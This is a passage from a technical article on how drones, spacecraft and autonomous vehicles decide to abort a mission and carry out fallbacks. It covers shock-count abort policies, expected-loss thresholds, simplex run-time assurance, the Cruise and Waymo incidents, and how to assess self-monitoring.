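| Chance of surviving each later shock | 0.82 times the chance for the previous one |

The drone can land at its base or at either of two other sites, the nearest of which is 2.8 km from the target. Flying fast reduces the number of shocks on the way out but drains the battery. At 62 km/h, the drone reaches the target in just under ten minutes with about 23 watt-hours left. Even at its most economical speed it uses 12 watt-hours per kilometre, so it needs 34 watt-hours to reach the nearest site. It passes the point of no return after about 8.3 minutes, when it can no longer reach any landing site even if it aborts.

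Levitin and colleagues searched for the speed and abort rule that gave the highest success probability for each required level of survival.

| Speed on the way out | When a shock triggers an abort | Success | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.6 km/h | Never | 0.882 | 0 |
| 58.8 km/h | Never | 0.859 | 0.82 |
| 53 km/h at first, then faster | In the first 56% of the flight | 0.554 | 0.90 |
| 55.6 km/h | In the first 87.5% of the flight | 0.41 | 0.91 |
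| 37 km/h at first, then faster | In the first 81% of the flight | 0.435 | 0.91 |

When aborting helped at all, the best policy was to abort at the first shock. The drone's filter against interference weakens with every shock, so the chance of surviving the second is only 74%. With m = 1, the success probability is:

R = e^(−5.7ξτ) × Σ P(k) × Q(k)

Here τ is the duration of the outward flight in hours, and ξ is the fraction of it during which a shock triggers an abort. P(k) is the chance of k shocks in the rest of that flight, and Q(k) is the chance of surviving them. For the policy in the fourth row, the first factor is about 0.41, so nearly all the failures are aborts.

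Out of every hundred drones, that policy brings home nine more than the one in the second row but completes 45 fewer missions, so it is worthwhile only if a drone is worth more than about five successful missions. Starting slowly recovers a little of the lost success, because the drone stays close to base while a shock can still make it turn back. A bigger battery helps more. With a required survival probability of 0.90, increasing the capacity from 200 to 280 watt-hours raises the probability of success from 0.554 to 0.745.

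These policies assume a known shock rate. If the rate is unknown, the time between shocks gives information about it. *A new self-adaptive mission aborting policy for systems operating in uncertain random shock environment* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) applies this idea to a ten-minute delivery flight with between 1 and 7 shocks an hour. If the first shock doesn't trigger an abort, the drone turns back only if a second follows within a certain time, which is shorter the later the first shock came. For a required survival probability of 0.90 at the highest shock rate, this more complicated rule raised the average success probability only slightly, from 0.851 under the standard policy to about 0.865.

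### Using wear, elapsed time and warning signals

A shock count is only an indirect sign of damage, and some policies use measured wear instead. *Risk control of mission critical systems* combines wear with operating time. The system aborts if wear reaches a limit early on, but continues if it reaches the limit late. The paper's example is the inertial navigation unit of a drone on inspection flights. In *Optimal Condition-Based Mission Abort Decisions*, Qiu, Maillart and colleagues base the decision on how long a known defect has lasted. In *Optimal condition-based parameter learning and mission abort decisions*, Yang, Ma and colleagues use live measurements of accumulated damage.

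Other policies respond to warning signals. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) describes one that aborts on a single warning if enough of the mission remains, and another that waits for a set number of warnings. It calls such rules easy to implement but not optimal. The survey drone's position alarm is such a signal, and a fixed rule would abort at the same point whether the drone cost as much as five surveys or twenty.

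### The survey drone's threshold

Suppose the survey is worth 1 and the drone 5. The chance of loss per hour is a constant rate of 0.02 if the drone is healthy and 0.5 if it is impaired. With a constant rate r, the chance of losing the drone within t hours is:

P(loss) = 1 − e^(−rt)

Continuing means 1.5 hours of exposure, while aborting reduces that to half an hour but makes mission failure certain. Like Levitin and colleagues' reconnaissance mission, the survey counts as a success once the work is done, even if the drone crashes on the way home.

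| | Healthy | Impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the survey fails if the drone continues | 2.0% | 39.3% |
| Chance of losing the drone if it continues | 3.0% | 52.8% |
| Chance of losing the drone if it aborts | 1.0% | 22.1% |
| Expected loss from continuing | 0.17 | 3.03 |
| Expected loss from aborting | 1.05 | 2.11 |

The expected losses are the chance that the survey fails plus five times the chance of losing the drone. If p is the probability of impairment, the two choices are equally good when:

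0.17(1 − p) + 3.03p = 1.05(1 − p) + 2.11p

This gives a threshold of p = 0.49, above which aborting has the lower expected loss. If the drone is worth 20, the threshold is about 0.10.

After the alarm, the probability is 0.50. The cheaper drone's expected loss is then 1.60 if it continues and 1.58 if it aborts, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, so the choice is borderline. The more expensive drone's expected loss is 5.8 if it continues and 3.3 if it aborts, so it should turn back.

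The assumption that success doesn't depend on the drone's return holds for a drone that transmits its pictures. But the survey drone is out of radio contact, so a crash on the way home would also mean losing its images unless someone recovered them. Counting that loss lowers the thresholds slightly, to 0.45 and 0.09.

The loss rate for an impaired drone matters much more. At 0.2 per hour instead of 0.5, the cheaper drone's threshold rises to almost 1, so aborting is hardly ever worthwhile. At 1 per hour, the threshold falls to 0.36. Few operators have flown enough impaired drones to know this rate well, and it may also change during the flight. Sun and colleagues found that assuming a constant rate of failure after a defect could raise costs by nearly 20% in a case where the rate wasn't constant.

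The threshold also rises as the work gets done. If the flight home always takes half an hour, the drone should turn back above these probabilities:

| Work left | Drone worth 5 | Drone worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 45 minutes | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 30 minutes | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 15 minutes | Never | 0.49 |

With less than about 27 minutes of work left, the cheaper drone should finish even if it is certainly impaired. It has to survive the flight home either way, and the remaining work adds too little risk to justify giving up the survey. Sun and colleagues prove that a more general model also always has a time after which aborting is unnecessary.

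They also report that before that time, aborting is best only while the probability of a defect is within a range that ends below 100%. A rule that aborts whenever it confirms a defect would then sometimes be wrong. The survey drone's simpler calculation has no such upper limit, so if aborting is right at 60%, it is also right at 100%.

### Waiting for another reading

The drone's third option is to keep working while it collects more evidence, and Sun and colleagues include this in their model. A defect is hidden, unlike a failure, which is obvious when it happens, so the software updates its estimate of the probability of a defect after each reading. It then compares the expected loss from aborting now with the expected loss from continuing until the next reading.

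Suppose the survey drone can run a further check that takes five minutes. The check raises an alarm in 90% of impaired drones and 10% of healthy ones, and its errors are independent of the position alarm's. The probability of impairment starts at 0.50, rises to 0.90 if the check raises an alarm, and falls to 0.10 if it doesn't. The drone turns back after an alarm and otherwise finishes the survey.

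Waiting adds risk, because a drone that turns back five minutes later has been exposed for five minutes longer. Including this risk, the expected loss for the cheaper drone is 1.30, well below the 1.58 for aborting at once. With such a check available, the drone should abort immediately only if the probability of impairment is above 0.77, and should continue without the check only if it is below 0.11.

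A weaker check may not be worth waiting for. The received-power measurement considered earlier gives no warning after about 94% of position alarms, and the absence of a warning lowers the probability of impairment only from 0.50 to 0.48. That is just enough to change the decision for the cheaper drone, but changing it reduces the expected loss by only about 0.01. Inspection and aborting therefore have to be planned together. *Optimal inspection and mission abort policies for systems subject to degradation*, by Zhao, Sun and colleagues, does this for systems that wear out gradually.

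Luo, Xing and Levitin (2025), in *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection*, point out that policies that count shocks typically assume perfect detection, although real detectors miss some shocks and report others that never happened. For the reconnaissance drone at 55.6 km/h, one false report an hour would cut the success probability from 0.41 to about 0.35, because the drone returns home at the first report.

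### When the way back is longer than the way forward

A late abort can reduce both the chance of completing the mission and the chance of saving the system. *Multi-attempt missions with multiple rescue options* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) gives the example of a drone that carries three containers 120 km at 80 km/h and meets an average of five shocks an hour. Once the drone passes the halfway point, its base is further away than its destination. In the paper's calculations, allowing aborts until near the end of the flight could lose more drones than never aborting.

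After 90 km, the drone would meet about 1.9 more shocks on average if it continued to its destination, and 5.6 if it flew back in the same conditions. If it dropped all its containers, it could climb to an altitude with fewer shocks and return at 125 km/h, meeting only 0.9 on the way back. A late abort makes sense if the drone has a safer way home, and designers have to check this for each part of the route before take-off.

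The survey drone's calculation has the same problem because it assumes a half-hour return. If a headwind doubled that to an hour, a drone with 15 minutes of work left would be exposed for an hour even if it aborted at once. Turning back also fails if the battery can't cover the distance. The software should therefore calculate the point of no return from the current wind and power draw, and decide whether to abort before the drone reaches it.

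### Harm to bystanders

The calculations so far account only for the mission and the vehicle. Rodrigues and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of the field, whose models are mostly designed to cut costs or improve survival. For example, the reconnaissance drone's first policy gives the highest success probability, 0.882, but every drone that reaches the target then runs out of power before it can land. The model counts the loss of the drone but not the risk that it will fall on the houses of people living near the target.

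One remedy is to assign a value to injuries and include it in the expected loss. Suppose the survey drone's direct route home reaches a village after 15 minutes and takes six minutes to cross it, and a crash there has a 1% chance of injuring someone. If there is a 50% chance that the drone is impaired, turning back now carries an injury risk of about 1 in 4,400. Finishing the survey first lowers the risk to about 1 in 7,000, but only because the drone might crash in the fields before it reaches the village.

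A detour around the village would add ten minutes to the flight and raise the expected loss by 0.16, since the cheaper drone would be more likely to crash elsewhere. Under the approach that puts a price on injury, the detour is worthwhile only if that price is more than about 730 times the value of the survey. This approach could therefore justify flying over the village because the drone was more expensive. That is hard to defend to the villagers, who take the risk without owning the drone or benefiting from the survey.

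A hard limit avoids this. The operator or a regulator sets a maximum risk to bystanders, for example 1 in 100,000 per flight. The software rejects every option above the limit, then picks the remaining option with the lowest expected loss. Here it rejects the direct route, whatever the survey or the drone is worth, and the drone takes the detour.

A fair objection is that a limit hides a trade-off between survival and mission success. Raising the reconnaissance drone's required probability of survival from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers its probability of success by about 12 percentage points, which implies that losing one drone is as bad as failing about twelve missions. A limit also treats a risk just below it as acceptable and one just above it as forbidden, although the two are practically the same. An impaired drone may also have no option that meets the limit.

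These are good reasons to choose the limit carefully, but they don't make pricing better for harm to people. With a limit, accountable people decide before the flight how much risk is acceptable, and that decision doesn't change in the air, however valuable the survey is. If no option meets the limit, the software should choose the one with the lowest risk to people and ignore the value of the survey and the drone. Risk estimates should also be pessimistic, since test flights can't confirm a probability that low.

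### Provoking an abort

Abort models usually treat shocks as random events, but an adversary who knows the policy can choose when to cause one. The reconnaissance drone, for example, turns back after any shock in the first 87.5% of its flight, so one short pulse of interference early in each flight would reduce its success probability from 0.41 to zero. The attacker wouldn't need to damage anything, and the survival figures might still look good.

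The survey drone has the same weakness. A ground transmitter could make its satellite position jump briefly and then switch off. The drone would be working normally, but the alarm would put its estimated probability of impairment at 0.50. The expensive version would turn back every time, so an attacker could keep it away from an area with a cheap transmitter.

If the operator knows about these provocations, the software can allow for them. Suppose an attacker sets off harmless alarms on one in ten healthy flights. The probability of impairment after an alarm then falls from 0.50 to about 0.08, and even the expensive drone should continue. But an attacker can exploit this adjustment by provoking harmless alarms for a few weeks, until the operator learns to discount them, and then starting the real attack.

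A better defence is to make an abort harder for an attacker to provoke. After a position alarm, the drone could switch to navigating by camera and turn back only if a second source, such as its battery or the camera itself, shows that it can't finish safely. The attacker would then have to interfere with both the drone's positioning and the second source. Over snow the camera may not be good enough to navigate by, in which case a provoked alarm would still end the survey.

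In borderline cases, the software can also choose at random. For the cheaper drone at a probability of 0.50, continuing half the time raises the expected loss by only about 0.01, and the attacker can no longer count on an abort. Choosing at random would be a bad idea for the expensive drone, for which continuing is much worse, and wrong for a limit that protects bystanders. If an attacker can make the drone's sensors show that it is about to exceed such a limit, the drone should still abort, and the operator has to accept the lost survey.

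### Trying again

If the operator can repeat the survey the next day, a failed mission costs less. Suppose the cost of failure falls from 1 to 0.3. The cheaper drone's threshold drops from 0.49 to about 0.13, and the position alarm becomes a clear reason to turn back. Turning back works well for faults, which a technician can repair overnight. If someone is provoking the alarms, it can lead to a series of aborted flights, each with its own risk of a crash. The operator should therefore recalculate the cost of failure after each abort, and change the route or the time of day before the next attempt.

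Levitin and colleagues studied a delivery drone that can return to base, have its filter replaced and try again within 2.5 hours. Losing the drone cost 130. When a failed delivery cost 700, allowing five attempts instead of one reduced the expected loss from 626 to 604. The best policy was to abort readily in the early attempts and never in the last, when no further chance remained. This did better than applying the same rule to every attempt.

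When a failed delivery meant a loss of only 100, extra attempts raised the expected loss from 111 with one attempt to 136 with five, because each attempt put the drone at risk again. Even a single attempt had a higher expected loss than leaving the drone on the ground, where the loss would have been exactly 100. An abort policy should therefore always include the option of not taking off.

The model also assumes that each attempt starts with the drone as good as new. That is reasonable for a filter that a technician can replace, but an attacker keeps what they learned from the previous attempt. Levitin and colleagues describe this problem for software that processes sensitive data on a cloud server. Even a failed attack can reveal something about the server's protection, which makes later attacks more likely to succeed. The software therefore moves its data to another server after a set number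 of attacks. The equivalent for a drone would be to repair the damage and also change whatever the attacker may have learned, such as its route or alarm threshold.

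## Carrying out the abort without outside help

After the survey drone decides to turn back, it still has to fly for half an hour, find its landing site and come down without hitting anything. Each step needs working parts and accurate readings. Aborting is therefore a task with its own performance standard and operating limits, and the software should estimate how well the drone can do it, just as it does for the survey. The estimate matters more for the abort, because the drone aborts only after something has gone wrong.

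### What each fallback requires

| System | Fallback | What it requires | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Safe mode: switch off everything non-essential, face the Sun and wait for commands | Control of its orientation, correct stored settings, a working receiver | During an engine burn that can't wait |
| Drone | Return to base | A true position, enough charge, a clear route | In a strong headwind, over people, or with a false position |
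| Drone | Land at once | A height measurement and a clear patch of ground | Over water, roads or crowds, or where someone could capture it |
| Road vehicle | Stop in the lane or pull over | Brakes, and for pulling over also steering and a correct picture of the surroundings | In fast traffic, on a railway crossing, or with a person under the car |
| Ship | Hold position | Engines, fuel and a true position | In a shipping lane, or upwind of rocks if the engines might fail |

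Safe mode suits spacecraft because a probe with its solar arrays in sunlight can often wait for a long time. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter stayed in safe mode from 26 August to 8 December 2009. But waiting is safe only if the probe faces the right way. NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006 because, after it entered safe mode, the wrong orientation to the Sun overheated its batteries. Lunar Trailblazer's safe mode had a similar pointing error. Engineers sometimes disable safe mode briefly, as they did when the Cassini probe had to fire its engine to enter orbit around Saturn, because a shutdown then would have meant losing most of the mission anyway.

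Drones that normally fly in radio contact usually have a lost-link procedure. The software waits several seconds for the signal to return, climbs to a preset height to clear obstacles, flies to a preset point and lands. Because the route is fixed, the operator and other air traffic know where the drone will go. Anyone who has watched it before also knows, and jamming the signal will send the drone there. The survey drone is meant to fly out of contact, so losing the signal can't trigger its abort. Its operator can instead set a latest time for turning back, which works without a link.

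A ship must keep running its engines to hold its position. If they stop, a current of half a metre per second will carry it 1.8 km in an hour, so it needs a further fallback, such as an anchor in shallow water.

### A simple controller and a switch

Engineers can verify a routine that brakes and hovers much more thoroughly than a neural network that plans routes. The simplex architecture uses this difference. It has a complex controller that does the task, a simple verified controller that only keeps the vehicle safe, and a decision module that switches between them. In every control period, it works like this:

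1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the vehicle's state at the end of the period if it carries out that command.
3. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe from that state.
4. If so, it passes the command on. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The third step needs an exact definition. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operational limit. The recoverable set R contains the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the vehicle inside R for ever. If x is the current state, u the proposed command, w a disturbance such as a gust, and f the prediction, the decision module accepts u only if:

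f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every disturbance w that the designers allow for

Suppose the drone is flying at speed v towards a mast at distance d, and the simple controller can brake at a rate a. The drone can stop in time if:

d ≥ v² / (2a)

A drone flying at 10 metres per second and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 20 metres to stop. Switching controllers with 20 metres left would still be too late. If the decision module checks every 0.2 seconds, and the complex controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the drone might cover another 2.1 metres and reach 10.6 metres per second. It would then need 22.5 metres to stop, so the switch has to happen with 24.5 metres left. At 15 metres per second, the same calculation gives 52 metres.

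These distances are accurate only if the braking figure is. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, a drone that starts to brake at 24.5 metres will hit the mast at about 5 metres per second. The simple controller works correctly, but its designers' model overestimated the braking. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that how engineers characterise the recoverable set limits how safe the switching logic can be. The set also has to cover every quantity that can run out. For example, the point of no return for the drone's battery is the edge of a recoverable set defined by charge, distance and wind.

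Most vehicles have more than two quantities to track, and engineers have several ways to describe the set of recoverable states. For simple controllers, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) uses an ellipsoid containing the states for which xᵀPx < 1. Here x lists the deviations from the target state, and P is a matrix derived from the controller's settings. Suppose a drone can recover from being up to 5 metres off course or from drifting sideways at up to 4 metres per second, but not from both extremes at once, and P has no cross terms. If the drone is 3 metres off course and drifting at 2 metres per second, xᵀPx is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, so the drone is inside the set. At 4 metres and 3 metres per second, xᵀPx is 1.20 and the drone is outside, although neither deviation exceeds its own limit.

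The backup controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll and pull-up to keep fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. It also describes designs that don't assume the backup controller is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), for instance, the decision module stores a sequence of commands. Such designs check each new sequence during operation and fall back on a stored safe one if the check takes too long. Engineers don't have to calculate the whole set in advance, but the system needs a fast computer and an accurate simulation on board.

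Neither approach helps if the switch fails. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every control period, and the original simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An attacker who controls the whole computer can stop the switch from running. Borghoff and colleagues' simulated drones therefore needed a separate gate to enforce their safety boards' decisions.

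The aviation standard for this kind of design is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. It provides an architectural framework for run-time assurance, in which a system monitors a complex function and can switch away from it, so designers don't have to prove the function safe in advance. ASTM intends it for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf software. ASTM approved the current edition, F3269-21, in July 2021 and published it that November to replace the first edition of 2017. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explain the thinking behind the revision, the earlier title covered only unmanned aircraft, whereas the new one covers aircraft systems in general. Designers can use the framework to identify the components they need, but they still have to work out the recoverable set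 for their own aircraft.

### When the fallback needs the suspect part

In the usual simplex design, both controllers receive the same sensor data, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes for a drone. This protects against a bug in the complex controller but not against a false sensor reading, which reaches both controllers and usually the decision module.

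Suppose the transmitter on the hill has shifted the survey drone's position readings 540 metres to the east over an hour. The drone detects the falsification, aborts, and flies home using its satellite receiver. It will stop when the receiver reports that it is above its base. If the shift has stayed at 540 metres, the drone will be 540 metres west of the base. If the transmitter keeps shifting the readings at the same rate during the half-hour flight home, the error will be 810 metres.

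Designers can rule out such plans before take-off. For each alarm, they list the parts it makes suspect, S. For each fallback, they list the parts it depends on, D. The software may use a fallback only if the two lists have nothing in common:

D ∩ S = ∅

A position alarm makes the satellite receiver suspect, so it rules out the ordinary return to base. The drone then has these options:

| Option | What it relies on | Main limit |
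|---|---|---|
| Fly home by camera and stored map | Visible ground features | Fails over snow, sand or water, in fog and at night |
| Fly home by compass, airspeed and time | Compass, airspeed sensor, clock, wind estimate | Error grows throughout the flight |
| Land at once | Height sensor, camera | Needs clear ground, and may leave the drone in the attacker's hands |
| Open a parachute | A parachute and enough height | Nobody can steer it |

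A drone flying by compass may get back within radio range, where its operator can take over, but it won't be accurate enough to find a landing pad. In half an hour at 10 metres per second, it covers 18 km. Over that time, a heading error of 2 degrees would put it 630 metres off, and an error of 0.5 metres per second in the wind estimate would put it 900 metres off. If these errors are at right angles, the total is about 1.1 km. A drone descending by parachute at 5 metres per second from a height of 100 metres will drift 160 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second. That much drift is too dangerous beside a motorway, though acceptable over farmland.

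Over a snowfield, the camera becomes suspect too, and the drone can't reliably choose a landing spot, so flying by compass is probably the best option left. If a magnetic disturbance also set off a compass alarm, none of the controlled fallbacks in the table would be available. Designers should look for such combinations in advance and either add an independent part or keep the drone out of places where they can occur.

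### Moving when the car should have stayed

A fallback can also fail because the software misreads the situation, even when every part works. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses the investigation reports to reconstruct what the car did.

| Time after impact | Event |
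|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 seconds | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect, with the car already moving |
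| 5.8 seconds | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The Cruise car's emergency stop worked, but the manoeuvre that followed, which the designers had added for safety, caused the harm from the dragging. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Because the subsystem misjudged the impact, it chose the wrong fallback. Pulling over would have achieved little anyway, since the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Koopman notes that a mapping error contributed to the decision to move.

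Integrity checks wouldn't have prevented this, because the investigators found no hardware or software failure. A check on the car's own motion ended the dragging by responding to the slipping wheel, though it didn't identify the cause. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A progress check of this kind is worth running during a fallback as well as during the main task.

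The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this name overstates the requirement, because the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, suggests that the car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving after it hit a pedestrian. The remote staff needed only a few seconds to connect, but the car waited just a twentieth of a second.

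A Waymo car in Santa Monica later followed that pattern. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the car stopped in its lane after hitting a child who had run into the road, and moved to the kerb after a remote agent had called the emergency services and given it directions. A vehicle with no link to a remote agent can't get such directions, so after any contact with a person it should stay where it is unless staying is clearly more dangerous than moving, as on a railway crossing.

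Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, that would be between about five such collisions a year and one every two years. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) attributes the loss of Cruise's permit and the company's eventual closure to the crash and to a crash report that left out the dragging. A law firm's review, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator, found that staff had relied on a video to disclose the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

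### Staying when the cars should have moved

Stopping can be the wrong choice too, especially when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

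*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's figures that 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, and that 96% of these ended when the car drove on. The other 4% is about 64 stops, which fits the count of at least 63 manual retrievals that the county transport authority, SFCTA, reported after a hearing. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

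Asking remote staff for help and waiting is a sensible fallback for a single car, but every other car may need the same staff at the same moment. Suppose 20 people each take a minute to answer a request. They can handle ten requests in ten minutes. If 400 cars ask within those ten minutes, the staff will answer 200, and the last car will wait about ten minutes more. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

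Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but the information has to reach the car, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A car could instead infer an outage without a network connection if it passes several dark signals in a row.

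The same weakness has appeared elsewhere since. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped because of what police called a system malfunction. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Nobody was injured, but some passengers were afraid to get out. In one car, a message on the screen said staff would arrive within five minutes, but none came.

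A stationary car also keeps using power. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck among crowds and road closures after a fireworks display in San Francisco. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that some sat until their batteries ran out. A car that stops should therefore keep enough charge to move again and use it to leave a traffic lane while it still can.

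### Adapting instead of aborting

Some systems have no good fallback. A boat taking on supplies a few metres from another vessel can't simply switch off its engines when a thruster fails. It may do better to change how it steers and carry on, at least until the boats have separated.

DARPA has funded work on this in its Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme. DARPA's *LINC* page describes software that compares a vehicle's behaviour with a learned model, checks whether any difference threatens stability or control, replaces the control law if necessary, and informs the operator (a person or another program).

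Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, tested such a system with MIT in late 2025. An uncrewed boat 1.5 metres long had to hold its position beside a 5-metre one, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea. The team added wind, thruster failures and a simulated Venturi effect, the suction that draws two hulls together when water speeds up between them. In the assisted mode, a person steered while the software compensated for the hazards. In the guided mode, the person set the speed and position, and the software did the rest.

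| Mode | Time in the safe zone | Cut in average recovery time after a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 63% | – |
| Assisted | 82% | 34% |
| Guided | 94% | 61% |

Unmanned Systems Technology reports that the assisted mode cut time outside the safe zone to 6%, from 37% when a person steered by hand. These are the developer's own results, published without the number of runs. A conventional autopilot might also have beaten the person, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning. A person also set the goals in every mode.

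Adaptation has risks that a fixed fallback avoids, because adaptation relies on the sensors to show how the vehicle has changed. If the software estimates that a thruster delivers only 60% of its normal force, it will raise its commands by two thirds to compensate. If the thruster was fine and the speed readings were false, the boat will push two thirds too hard, possibly into the other hull. An attacker who shifts the readings slowly could make the software learn a wrong model without setting off any alarm.

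Learned responses can also be surprising. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) describes an earlier test on US Army robots in which high winds damaged one robot's treads. The robot positioned its body like a sail and let the wind help push it up the slope. Its developers were pleased, but nobody had verified that manoeuvre in advance.

A cautious designer would treat the adapting controller as the complex controller in a simplex design, with a fixed controller as backup and a switch between them. The recoverable set must be updated as the vehicle changes. If damage halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles, and a switch that still uses the old figure will act too late.

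### Resuming when nobody can confirm recovery

Once a fallback has worked, the system may be able to return to its task. For spacecraft, human operators usually manage this by downloading the diagnostic data and restarting the instruments one at a time. A system without a communication link needs a rule for returning to its task on its own.

Simplex designs have a rule for switching back to the complex controller, which *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* calls reverse switching. If the drone used the same 24.5-metre limit for both switches, it would brake until it was safe, hand control back, accelerate and brake again, possibly several times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents this with a dwell time, a minimum period in which the simple controller has to stabilise the vehicle before the switch back.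 Designers can also require a larger margin for switching back, say 40 metres.

A stable vehicle may still have the original problem, however. Suppose an intermittent fault shows itself on average λ times a minute while it is present, and there is a probability p that it is still there when the fallback begins. After t quiet minutes, the probability that it remains is:

P(still present) = p e^(−λt) / (p e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

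If p starts at 50% and symptoms occur every ten minutes on average, ten minutes without a symptom lower p to 27%, and half an hour lowers it to below 5%. An unattended ground station can easily wait that long. Waiting in the air would use up half the survey drone's remaining working time, so it should normally go home and leave the decision to a technician.

The formula doesn't apply to an attacker, who can stay quiet until the system resumes. After a suspected attack, the system therefore needs independent confirmation before resuming, just as it does before accepting a rejected satellite position again. If an integrity check has failed, that confirmation has to come from outside the suspect software, for example from a separate security chip.

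Two further rules limit the damage from a wrong decision. The system should resume with the least risky part of its task, which for the drone means the strips closest to home. It should also count its attempts and stay in the fallback after, say, the second failure. Both the count and any correction must survive a restart. Otherwise, a fault that reboots the computer will reset the count every time. Lunar Trailblazer's pointing correction did not survive a restart.

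## Showing that the self-assessment can be relied on

Before the survey drone flies out of radio contact, somebody other than its designers should check its self-assessment. This assessor could be a regulator, an insurer or an engineer who works for the customer. Watching the drone turn back correctly twice is weak evidence, because a drone that misses one problem in five would pass both tests 64% of the time. The assessor should ask for five things, in this order:

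1. The claim: what the self-assessment does and how often it may fail. For example, when the drone's position is wrong by more than 50 metres, an alarm follows within a minute in at least 99% of cases.
2. The conditions: the wind, terrain, light, faults and attacks that the claim covers.
3. The test evidence: how many trials there were, who chose them, and all the results, including the bad ones.
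4. The argument for independence: why a failure of the drone's main functions won't also disable the check.
5. The checks after deployment: what the operator will record, and which results would make the operator withdraw the claim.

Designers have to write the claim and fix the alarm thresholds before the trials. If they adjust a threshold until the monitor catches every fault in a set of trials, those trials no longer show how well it will work on new faults.

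### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Average gap between the stated chance of success and the actual frequency | The same forecast for every flight |
| Misses | Share of real problems without an alarm | A monitor that aborts everything |
| False alarms | Share of normal flights with an alarm | A monitor that never raises an alarm |
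| Warning time | Time between the alarm and the last moment when a fallback would still work | A few very late alarms, if the figure is an average |
| Harm prevented | Crashes and injuries without the monitor, minus those with it | The missions it cost |
| Useful work lost | Tasks that would have succeeded but that the monitor stopped | The crashes it prevented |

If 90% of all flights succeed, a drone that forecasts 90% before every flight has no calibration error, but it also forecasts 90% before a flight into a thunderstorm. The assessor should therefore also ask for the AUC, which measures how well the forecasts separate successful flights from failed ones. If the fallback takes 30 seconds, an alarm that comes 20 seconds before a crash should count as a miss.

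*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) considers how such measures differ before, during and after a task. Separate figures for each stage are useful because a correct warning before take-off means only that the survey is lost, whereas a drone that gives the same warning in the air still has to fly home.

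### The monitor that always aborts

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 planned flights would end in a crash. A monitor that cancels every flight before take-off misses none of these 50. The last column uses the earlier values of 1 for a survey and 5 for the drone, and counts a cancelled flight as a lost survey.

| Monitor | Misses | False alarms | Crashes prevented | Good surveys lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
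| None | 100% | 0% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 300 |
| Always aborts | 0% | 100% | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 1,000 |
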